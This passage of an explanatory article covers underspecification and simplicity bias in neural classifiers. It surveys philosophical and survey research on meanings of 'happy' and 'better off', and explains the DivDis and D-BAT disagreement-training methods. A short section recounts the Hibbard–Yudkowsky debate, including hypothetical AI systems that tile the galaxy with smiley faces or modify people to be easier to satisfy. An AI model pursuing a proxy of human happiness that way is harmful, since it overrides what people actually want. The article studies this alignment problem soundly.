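# Training classifiers to disagree as a way to find rival meanings of "happy" and "better off"

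## Why can the same labelled examples fit several meanings of "happy"?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "happy" or "not happy". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which people train on labelled data, meaning inputs with the right labels attached. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network's answers match those labels. New inputs that nobody has labelled are called unlabelled data.

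Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs in which everyone who smiles feels pleasure and no one else does. The smiling people are labelled "happy", and the trained classifier gets every example right. It then gets a new photograph of a shop assistant who smiles politely at a customer but feels no pleasure. The shop assistant is happy if "happy" means "smiling", but not if it means "feeling pleasure". The labelled photographs fit both meanings, and so would ten thousand more of the same kind.

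"Smiling" and "feeling pleasure" are two readings of the label. A reading is a candidate meaning that people could recognise and state, and its extension is the set of all cases it applies to, seen or unseen. The two extensions match within the labelled photographs but differ outside them. A cross case is an input, like the polite smile, that one reading applies to and the other does not. When the labelled data contain no cross cases, the two readings are in complete correlation.

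In training, the classifier learns a hypothesis, a single rule that maps inputs to labels. The hypothesis may match one reading of "happy", a blend of readings, or an unnamed quirk of the studio lighting. A photograph doesn't directly record pleasure, so a hypothesis can match the pleasure reading only as far as pleasure leaves visible signs.

Even this toy case has more than two solutions. The person in a photograph may or may not be smiling, and may or may not feel pleasure, which makes four kinds of photograph. The labelled data contain only two of them, those with both and those with neither. Each of the other two kinds could take either label, so four rules fit the data, with "happy" meaning smiling, pleasure, both, or at least one of them. Real images allow far more rules. In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on teaching machines human concepts, Yudkowsky considers black-and-white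 images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2 to the power 65,536 such images, and the number of ways to sort them into positive and negative cases is 2 to the power of that number. How a classifier treats new inputs must therefore also depend on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some hypotheses among those that fit the examples equally well.

When several hypotheses fit the labelled data equally well but differ on other inputs, this is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with equally good scores on held-out data, which are examples that the developers set aside before training and use as a test. These examples come from the same source as the training data, so in the running example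 they too contain only pleased smilers, and a perfect score on them doesn't show which meaning of "happy" the classifier has learned.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) define the set of all hypotheses whose average error on the source of the labelled data is at most some small number ε. Any two of these hypotheses give nearly identical answers on data from that source, so such data give no reason to prefer one to the other. In their example, the pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort them by animal and another by background, both without a mistake, and the label of a single cow in the desert would distinguish the two.

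### Why training returns one hypothesis, and usually the easiest

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong answers on the labelled data. It ends with one set of weights, which is one hypothesis. Once a rule about smiles has brought the loss close to zero, adding a rule about pleasure can barely lower it further. Held-out accuracy gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other. The choice isn't random, however, because neural networks tend to favour features that are easy to learn, an inductive bias called simplicity bias.

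Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme a network's preference for simple features can be. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to get every label right. To find out which half the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles hardly changed their outputs. On other, purely synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than more complex ones.

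In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used one dataset of simple drawn shapes and one of faces, which are somewhat closer to happiness than digits and trucks are. They arranged the training images so that several cues predicted the label equally well, then tested the networks on images in which the cues predicted different labels. With the shapes, the networks relied on colour far more than on scale, shape or orientation. With the faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. The ranking held across three quite different network designs and ten random starting points for each.

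Their explanation is that far more weight settings implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is much more likely to end up at a setting that implements a simple cue. The three cues together did not fully account for the networks' accuracy on faces, and Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks were also using a cue nobody had labelled.

Neither group tested facial expressions, but it is fairly safe to infer that a smile would be easier for a network to detect than pleasure. A smile is a shape in one part of the picture, while the signs of pleasure are fainter and depend more on the setting.

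In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain how more data can change which hypothesis a network learns. They treat learning as a problem of writing the labels down in as few bits as possible. The total for a hypothesis h is L(h) + N × D(h), where L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe h, N is the number of examples, and D(h) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because h predicts imperfectly. A crude shortcut has a small L and a larger D, so as N grows, a more complicated and more accurate hypothesis eventually has the lower total. When the group trained networks on coloured digits, the networks' preferred features changed much as the formula predicts. But more data has this effect only if the hypotheses differ in D. Under complete correlation, both hypotheses predict every label perfectly, so D is zero for each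 and the simpler one has the lower total however many photographs there are.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves the same tendency for actual network training, in a stylised setting. The inputs are lists of d entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two entries, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither entry alone gives any hint of the label, which makes the rule moderately hard to learn. The third entry is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples.

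They then train a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of making repeated small corrections. If λ is small enough (it must shrink faster than 1/log d as the lists get longer), the trained network is right on almost every input where the shortcut agrees with the XOR rule and wrong on almost every input where they disagree. This happens even with roughly enough data for the same kind of network to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

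According to the proof, both features grow by a constant factor per step early in training, but the shortcut starts far ahead. The network soon classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. These examples then produce only tiny corrections, and the XOR feature needs corrections to grow, so its growth nearly stops.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks and near-total correlation. When LaBonte and Muthukumar held λ at a large enough constant value in simulations, part of the network later learned the XOR rule, while another part kept the shortcut. Labelled cross cases can therefore allow a network to learn the harder feature, but the photographs of pleased smilers include no such cases.

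Training several networks and comparing them can still miss the harder feature. In an ordinary ensemble, each network sees the same labelled data but starts from different random weights, fixed by a number called the seed. When Shah and colleagues trained such ensembles on the digits and vehicles, the networks did not use the vehicles either. Lee and colleagues explain that every member has the same bias towards simple functions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks relied on the same coarse image patterns under every seed, although finer patterns predicted the label better. However, in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a method that picks out the dominant components in a spectral analysis of training produced networks that did use the vehicles.

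D'Amour and colleagues report evidence that seems to conflict with this. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, they found that networks identical except for the seed could behave quite differently on specially designed tests, and could even rely on different shortcuts. Both findings are probably right. When one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, networks learn it whatever the seed, but when several are about equally easy, the seed can affect which one they learn. An ensemble may therefore find a second meaning of "happy" by chance, but if all its members call the polite smile happy, that is only weak evidence that no other meaning fits. This is why researchers are interested in methods that train classifiers to disagree on unlabelled inputs.

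### Where the worry about happiness labels came from

The worry is older than most of these experiments. In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building simple machines that "learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions", voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result as the basic values of far more intelligent machines. The column was less crude than its critics' quotations suggest, since Hibbard also wanted machines to predict measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He also warned against maximising average happiness, because that might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

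Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers the objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. In a later version of the objection, the machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces instead. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He added that even a simple network can learn that difference from examples.

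In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is a different task from deciding whether both belong under one label. He imagined training a machine on smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones, then giving it new data that include molecular smiley faces. The training data fit both a classification that groups these faces with the smiles and one that doesn't. The machine adopts one or the other depending on how it performs induction, but the correct choice depends on what the person who labelled the data wanted.

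Yudkowsky was right on this narrow point. Hibbard was also right that labelled smileys would solve the problem of smileys, but somebody has to think of including them first, and Yudkowsky also claimed that people cannot list the borderline cases in advance. His best-known illustration is the story of an army network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of spotting tanks. It is weaker support, because he admitted that he could not trace it to a source. The later experiments on simplicity bias are much better evidence.

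Hibbard never accepted the smiley argument. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he concedes a different mistake, which is that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. That problem would remain even if the machine had learned exactly the intended meaning of "happy".

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, called the broader phenomenon "model splintering". A concept works well within the picture of the world in which people defined it, but when that picture changes, the concept can be extended in several natural ways that conflict. Pleasure, for example, is fairly clear for humans as they are now, but much less clear for edited brains or minds copied into computers. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong places such cases on a continuum from being in an unfamiliar place to a complete change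 in one's view of what exists. The polite smile is near the milder end of this continuum, and the molecular smiley is much further along.

### Spurious features and rival readings

Much of the research on shortcuts concerns "spurious features", a term that assumes we already know what the classifier should be detecting. Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the thin drain that doctors insert as treatment. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and then it does worse on untreated patients. We can call the drain spurious because doctors know it isn't the disease. LaBonte and Muthukumar can likewise call their third entry spurious because they wrote the correct rule themselves.

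A rival reading is different because it may be what the labeller meant. Someone labelling photographs "happy" for a toothpaste advertisement probably means the smile, while a psychologist who studies mood probably means the feeling. They could give the same photographs the same labels, even though the hypothesis that is right for one would be wrong for the other. The experiment by Scimeca and colleagues is closer to this situation than most, because none of the cues in their training images was the correct one.

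Researchers can score a classifier on the cross cases for X-rays or XOR because they know the right answers. They can't do this for "happy" until someone decides how to label the shop assistant's photograph. The labeller may never have decided, because a person who has only seen pleased people smiling can label every example without choosing whether "happy" refers to the smile or the pleasure.

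## Which readings of "happy" and "better off" are there to be found?

People use "happy" to mean more than smiling or feeling pleasure. Working out how many meanings a method has found, and how many it has missed, requires a list of the meanings people use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between two broad senses of "happiness", a psychological state and a life that goes well for the person living it. Philosophers usually call the second "well-being" or "welfare", and someone who is better off has more of it.

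### Readings of "happy"

The first two readings are already familiar: displayed expression, which covers laughter and other pleased looks as well as smiles, and felt pleasure.

Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, argues that happiness differs from pleasure and that many pleasures are no part of it. He also argues that pleasures are episodes, while happiness is partly a disposition to feel and react in certain ways. A woman in a good mood, for example, is easily amused and hard to upset even while she fills in a tax form. This gives a reading of "happy" as describing a person's overall emotional condition, including moods and tendencies as well as passing feelings.

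People can also be happy in the sense of being satisfied with their lives, which is a judgement rather than a feeling. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, quotes the usual survey question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers often call the answers "happiness", which the institute considers unhelpful because the word ordinarily refers to feelings.

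Campbell-Harris, in *The present is all there is to happiness*, describes a person whose days are mostly stressful and anxious but who, on reflection, judges their life to be good. He denies that this satisfaction is a separate kind of happiness, because he regards it as a small part of how the person feels in the present. Even if he is right, the person would answer a question about life satisfaction differently from one about today's mood, so these are still two readings of "happy" for someone who trains a classifier on such answers.

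Finally, in one everyday use of the word, people call someone happy only if that person feels good and lives decently. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao (2014), in *The Good in Happiness*, propose a variant in which happiness means having positive psychological states when one ought to have them. A man who delights in his neighbour's illness would not be happy on this account, however good he feels.

### Readings of "better off"

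In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and most philosophers still start from his list.

According to hedonism, a life goes better for a person the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, so a change that doesn't affect someone's experiences can't make that person better or worse off.

According to desire-satisfaction theories, people are better off when more of their desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the world is the way the person wants it to be, even if they don't know about it or enjoy it. Some versions count only the desires people would have if they were well informed.

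According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and some include moral goodness. Pleasure may be on the list, but it isn't the only item.

The table applies these readings to eight cases. The first five answer columns are readings of "happy" and the last three are readings of "better off". "Yes" means the person counts as happy, or as doing well in the respect described, and a dash means the description leaves the answer open. The experience machine, an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, gives people whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, while their bodies float in a tank. Adapted preferences are desires that people have shrunk to fit what they can get.

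| Case | Looks pleased | Feels pleasure now | Good emotional condition | Satisfied with life | Feels good and lives decently | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant who smiles politely but feels no pleasure | yes | no | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Contented person with a good life and a paralysed face | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
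| Depressed person laughing at a joke | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | – | – |
| Unhappy achiever: tense and anxious, but proud of real accomplishments | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Contented spouse whose partner is secretly unfaithful | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Person in the experience machine | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | no | no |
| Cheerful person in severe poverty with adapted preferences | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
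| Cheerful wrongdoer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | – |

A person who smiles, feels pleased and has a life that is going well in every way would get "yes" in all eight columns. So if the labelled data contain only such people and their complete opposites, they fit all eight readings.

Four of the cases are enough to tell the five readings of "happy" apart: the paralysed face, the joke, the achiever and the wrongdoer. If any one of these is missing, two readings give the same answers on the other three. Without the joke, for instance, felt pleasure and emotional condition give the same answers. The columns for emotional condition and hedonism are identical in all eight rows, so these cases cannot distinguish a classifier that has learned emotional condition from one that has learned welfare as a hedonist understands it.

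Some entries are open to dispute. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires may answer "no" for the person in poverty, who might want more after seeing how others live. The wrongdoer does badly on an objective list only if moral goodness is on it.

Philosophers also disagree about the experience machine. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. According to Theunissen, Richard Kraut used to hold that a good human life crucially involves exercising one's powers, but now values activity only as far as it affects conscious experience. Each theory of welfare therefore covers several readings, which can imply different answers about the same case.

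The case of the deceived spouse raises a similar question about "happy". In *Happiness and Ignorance*, Cahn (2018) argues that people can be happy while mistaken about their situation. Almost everyone is unaware of some threat to their future, so if ignorance ruled out happiness, we could no longer use the word to distinguish contented people from discontented ones.

### Does conduct affect whether people call someone happy?

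Several experiments have found signs of the moral reading in ordinary people's judgments. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe described a woman called Maria who enjoys her days and feels there is nothing she would rather do with her life. Some participants read that she was caring and had a loving family, good friends and worthwhile projects. Others read that she was vapid, had no real friends and cared only about parties and status. All participants then rated how much they agreed that Maria was happy.

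The caring Maria got much higher ratings. In a later paper, the group reported the effect as a Cohen's d of 1.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

Other participants read about a Maria who felt terrible all the time, and they rated whether she was *un*happy. The quality of her life made no significant difference to their ratings. "Unhappy" may therefore have one fewer reading than "happy", so collecting labels for "unhappy" and reversing them could produce different data from collecting labels for "happy".

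The shallow Maria is not exactly wicked, and her life lacks other things besides morality. *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) used starker contrasts, such as a nurse who gives sick children vitamins and a nurse who poisons them. Both nurses feel good almost every day, rarely feel bad and are highly satisfied with their lives. The study excluded participants who did not accept all three of these facts.

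The 269 remaining participants who read a single story gave "is happy" an average rating of 6.34 out of 7 for the good characters and 5.44 for the bad ones (d = 0.66). The effect was nearly as large among another 184 who read both versions (d = 0.55). Researchers who study happiness showed the same pattern.

Another experiment, with 203 people, compared two labels on the same stories. The average rating for whether the character "is happy" fell from 6.59 for good characters to 5.87 for bad ones, while the average for whether the character "feels good" barely changed, from 6.60 to 6.57. At least in these stories, "happy" did not simply mean feeling pleasure.

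Participants might just have been reluctant to credit bad people with something good. To test this, Phillips and colleagues showed one group a short lecture on the benefits of happiness and another a lecture on its harms. The lecture on harms lowered people's opinion of happiness but did not significantly change the effect of morality, which was large in this study (117 participants, d = 1.61). In another experiment, 201 participants rated a violent white supremacist as slightly happier than a shallow liar. This counts against both the idea that people withhold the word "happy" out of dislike and any reading on which happiness falls steadily as conduct gets worse.

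*Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023, working draft) looked at individual answers instead of averages. Of the participants who had read both versions, 67% gave the good and the bad character identical ratings. The figure was about 80% for the nurse but only 50% for an uncle who abuses his niece. Several who rated the uncle less happy explained that he must be mentally ill, deluded or secretly miserable.

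Kneer and Haybron then wrote stories about wrongdoing that the wrongdoer's own society accepts, since such people are less likely to seem disturbed. One story compared a slaveholder with a doctor in the American South of the early 1800s, and another compared a warrior who tortures outsiders with a merciful trader. Among 164 participants, the moral effect shrank to d = 0.35, and about four in five rated both characters equally happy. When asked directly, about four in five also said that for them "happy" concerned only a person's state of mind.

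In the slavery story, the slaveholder "takes great pleasure in everyday activities", while the doctor only "takes pleasure in many everyday activities". This mismatch may have hidden part of the moral effect, which was smaller in that story (0.23) than in the warrior story (0.44).

The free-text answers suggest that some participants who seem to use the moral reading are actually using the emotional-condition reading. They can accept that the uncle feels good and still suspect that something is wrong with him underneath. But about one participant in five chose the moral definition when it was stated explicitly, so a minority probably does use the moral reading. Among ten annotators, perhaps two would label by it, and a majority vote would remove almost all evidence of their reading.

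Ordinary judgements about welfare have received less attention. In *Happiness and Well-Being* (2024), Kneer and Haybron compared how much several expressions depend on a person's state of mind and on external conditions. All of them, including "doing well" and "good life", depended far more on state of mind. For about two thirds of participants, external conditions had no effect on "happy", but they did have some effect on "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life".

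The expressions that depend on external conditions also differ in meaning. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2023), Kneer and Haybron report that, for a large majority, bad character strongly reduced judgements that someone had a good life but did not affect judgements of happiness. A developer who asks annotators which of two people is "better off", "doing well" or "living a good life" may therefore collect three different sets of labels.

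### Feelings and life satisfaction in surveys

The vignette studies cover what people say about invented characters. Surveys in which people describe their own lives show whether their feelings correlate with how satisfied they judge themselves to be.

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers from a daily survey of US residents. The survey measured feelings with yes-or-no questions about the previous day. It measured life evaluation by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. The correlations between the ladder and the measures of feeling were all below 0.31 in size, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

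Positive feelings and ladder scores were also related to different circumstances. People who had spent the previous day alone reported fewer positive feelings, and the gap was seven times as large as the one between people with high and low incomes. On the ladder, the gap for a day alone was smaller than the gap for income. College graduates placed their lives clearly higher on the ladder than other people but reported hardly any more positive feelings.

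The survey's measure of positive feeling combined two readings by averaging reports of happiness, enjoyment, and frequent smiling and laughter. In a comparison with about 150 other countries, the United States ranked fifth for happiness but 33rd for smiling.

The paper became famous for its finding that life evaluation kept rising with the logarithm of income, while feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. This seemed to cleanly separate two readings, with a large group of rich people who were more satisfied than the merely comfortable but felt no better.

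Thirteen years later, Kahneman helped revise it. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed US adults, who had answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale on their phones. Average happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000. The curve flattened, at around $100,000, only among the least happy 15 to 20% at each income.

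Killingsworth and colleagues traced Kahneman and Deaton's earlier result to its yes-or-no questions. Most people could truthfully report some happiness, enjoyment and smiling on an ordinary day, and at high incomes the average score was 89% of the maximum. The questions could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, so the scale that Kahneman and Deaton took to measure happiness in effect measured unhappiness.

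In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) argue that the new result does not show how money affects unhappy people. The analysis behind it compares different people at different incomes without adjusting for anything else, and it does not follow the same unhappy people as they grow richer. Their objection does not affect the point about the questions.

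The revision weakens income as evidence that feelings and life evaluation differ, because on average both rise with income. The low correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, since coarse questions with a ceiling tend to lower any correlation. The different effects of solitude and education are harder to explain away. For anyone who collects labels, the most useful lesson may be that two experienced researchers with almost half a million answers misread what their own happiness scale measured.

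### How the source of the labels fixes the reading

In most emotion recognition datasets, outside annotators supply the labels. They can only judge what they see, hear or read, and the person who had the emotion may disagree with them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, as did five language models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa between the writers' labels and the outsiders' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

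The language models matched post authors' own labels better than the human annotators did for most emotions, and annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race did slightly better than those who did not. Agreement was nearly perfect when the post stated the emotion, as when a post labelled "joy" contained the word "happy". It was poor for a post that only introduced the author's pet dove, which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many authors also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional to others.

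Even the writers' labels for their own posts don't record only what they felt. Li and colleagues asked them to choose the emotions they believed the post *expressed*, and some of the posts were up to a year old. A writer who felt miserable while writing a cheerful birthday message could correctly label it "joy". The study therefore compares two people's views of a text at least as much as it compares what the writer felt with how it came across.

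*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similar mismatches in customer-service conversations, where some messages looked neutral to outsiders even though their writers reported annoyance. Of all the messages that looked neutral to outsiders or whose writers reported annoyance, 11.7% were in both groups.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well models trained on observers' judgments of speakers' emotions predict what the speakers report about themselves. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and about 0 for activation (how excited or calm the speaker is). When the speaker was talking about something personally significant, the valence score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

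This suggests that the choice of material affects how many cross cases a dataset contains. If people talk only about things that matter deeply to them, observers' labels and self-reports will often agree. Small talk and service encounters probably contain many more cross cases.

In some datasets, the way labels were collected rules out a reading. *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) used image generators to make more than 200,000 faces. A typical prompt asked for a close-up of a 30-year-old man who "seems to genuinely experience" amusement. Psychology experts then rated 2,500 of the faces for 40 emotions, including elation and contentment, on a scale from 0 to 7.

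The people in these pictures don't exist, so they feel nothing. Every positive label for elation would therefore be false on the felt-pleasure reading. The labels make sense only as descriptions of what a face displays, or perhaps of what a real person with that face would probably feel. The data cannot contain a cross case like the polite smile.

Schuhmann and colleagues also trained a model whose agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. This is a real success at recognising displays of emotion, but the experts' own agreement was not very high. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.58 for elation and 0.56 for amusement, but averaged only 0.19 over all 40 emotions. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that a model can imitate human judgements of emotion without grasping the underlying states.

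How much this matters depends on how closely facial expressions match feelings, which psychologists dispute. According to Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory, humans share a small set of evolved emotions, each with its own facial expression. EmoNet-Face instead follows Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which holds that the brain constructs emotions by interpreting bodily signals through concepts learned from a culture. Observers likewise use context to interpret faces, on this theory, so no single expression marks an emotion in all people and situations. Photographs in which display and feeling differ should be fairly uncommon outside polite or deceptive behaviour if Ekman is right, but common in all kinds of situations if Barrett is.

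Quality control can make such photographs rarer still in a dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues rejected generated faces with ambiguous expressions, and for one part of the dataset they kept an image as a positive example only if three annotators in a row agreed on the emotion. These rules are sensible for getting clean labels, but they would tend to remove the shop assistant if applied to photographs of real people, because annotators who suspect her smile is only polite would disagree with those who go by the smile alone.

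## How are classifiers trained to agree on labelled examples and disagree on new ones?

Quality control may remove every polite smile from the labelled data, but unlabelled photographs of polite smiles are easy to collect. A developer can use them without deciding whether the people in them are happy. The developer trains several classifiers that all get the labelled photographs right but give different answers on the unlabelled ones. If one classifier labels the shop assistant "happy" and another labels her "not happy", the labelled data evidently allow both answers. The developer can then look through the other disputed photographs to work out what each classifier responds to.

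Two research groups published methods of this kind in February 2022. Lee and colleagues introduced DivDis, and *Agree to Disagree*, by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, introduced D-BAT ("diversity-by-disagreement training"). Both methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, and the penalty grows as the classifiers' answers on the unlabelled data become more alike. They measure likeness differently, so they work best with different mixtures of unlabelled data.

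### DivDis: heads with independent answers

DivDis has two stages. Diversification, the only one that matters for finding rival readings, produces several hypotheses that disagree. Disambiguation then selects one of them using a little more information, such as a few extra labels.

The method uses one neural network with several output layers, called heads. The shared part of the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into a probability that the person is happy. Each head is therefore a separate hypothesis, although all the heads use the same list. At every training step, the network processes one batch of labelled photographs and one of unlabelled ones, which takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary step.

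The training loss has three terms. One is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers on labelled data. For a single photograph, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. If the label is "happy", a head that gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and a head that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. (All logarithms in this section are natural ones.)

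Another term is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much the answer of one head reveals about the answer of the other. For heads i and j it is

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ P(a, b) × log [ P(a, b) / (Pᵢ(a) × Pⱼ(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs for which head i predicts label a and head j predicts label b, while Pᵢ(a) and Pⱼ(b) are the shares for each head separately. The sum runs over all pairs of labels. Each head outputs probabilities rather than a single label, so the program estimates P(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each photograph and averaging the products over the batch.

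Mutual information alone would allow a trivial solution. A head could label every unlabelled photograph "not happy", and a constant answer reveals nothing about the answers of any other head. The remaining term, which can be called the balance term, discourages this. It compares the head's overall shares of "happy" and "not happy" with the shares Q(a) that the developer expects:

Bal(fᵢ) = Σ Pᵢ(a) × log [ Pᵢ(a) / Q(a) ]

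The balance term is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more. A developer who expects the proportion of happy people to be about the same in the unlabelled photographs as in the labelled ones can set Q to the shares in the labelled data.

The full objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ Bal(fᵢ)

CE(fᵢ) is the average cross-entropy of head i on the labelled data. The first and last sums run over all the heads, and the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much weight independence and balance get relative to accuracy on the labelled data. Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 in most of their experiments.

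### A worked example with 100 photographs

Suppose the unlabelled data consist of 100 photographs. In 25 the person smiles and feels pleasure, in 25 they only smile, in 25 they only feel pleasure, and in 25 they do neither. One head has learned to detect smiles and another to detect pleasure.

Each head labels 50 photographs "happy", and both give that label to the 25 pleased smilers, so P(happy, happy) is 0.25. The product of the separate shares is 0.5 × 0.5, also 0.25, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The same holds for the other three pairs of answers, so the mutual information is zero. Someone who knows that the smile head labelled a photograph "happy" still has only an even chance of guessing the pleasure head's label.

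The table pairs the smile head with this head and five other possible ones. In each pairing, both heads give only probabilities of 0 or 1, and the developer expects half the people to be happy.

| Second head | Photographs on which it disagrees with the smile head | Mutual information | Balance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the smile head | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| "Happy" only if smiling and pleased | 25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
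| "Happy" if smiling or pleased | 25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Pleasure head | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not happy" for everyone | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reverse of the smile head | 100 | 0.69 | 0 |

The last row shows why Lee and colleagues aim for independence instead of opposition. A reversed smile head responds only to smiles, but it disagrees with the smile head on every photograph, so rewarding disagreement alone would favour it over the pleasure head. Mutual information is as high for the reversed head as for a copy, because in both cases one head's answer completely determines the other's.

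In this example, only the pleasure head can label photographs like the labelled ones correctly and also be independent of the smile head. Suppose a new head correctly labels the 50 photographs that resemble the labelled data, which show pleased smilers and people who are neither pleased nor smiling. Let a be the probability that it labels a polite smile "happy", and b the probability that it labels an unsmiling but pleased person "happy". The new head then labels 25 + 25a + 25b photographs "happy", and both heads label 25 + 25a of them "happy". Because the smile head labels half of all the photographs "happy", independence requires it to label half of the new head's "happy" photographs "happy" too. This gives b = 1 + a. Since neither probability can exceed 1, a must be 0 and b must be 1, which is the pleasure reading.

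The calculation's encouraging result depends on two favourable conditions. First, the cross cases make up exactly half of the unlabelled data. This share is called the mix rate, and the result changes at other rates. Second, the head treats the familiar-looking unlabelled photographs as it treats the labelled ones, which real networks may not do.

Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a similar but simpler problem, classifying points on a plane. The labelled points lay only in the upper left and lower right quarters, so either coordinate was enough to tell the two classes apart. The unlabelled points covered all four quarters. For roughly the first hundred steps, the heads learned much the same rule. Then the mutual information fell, and one head came to rely on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical one. The heads still learned both rules when the researchers made one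 rule harder to learn by adding noise to the labelled data.

### D-BAT: a new model against a fixed one

D-BAT uses separate networks and trains them one after another. The first network trains in the ordinary way, so on the photographs of pleased smilers it would probably learn to detect smiles. Its weights then stay fixed while a second network trains on the same labelled data. For each unlabelled photograph, the second network has the additional loss

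−log( p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0) )

where p₁(1) is the probability that the first network gives to "happy", p₁(0) is the probability it gives to "not happy", and p₂ stands for the same probabilities from the second network. A number α sets how much this loss counts against cross-entropy on the labelled data.

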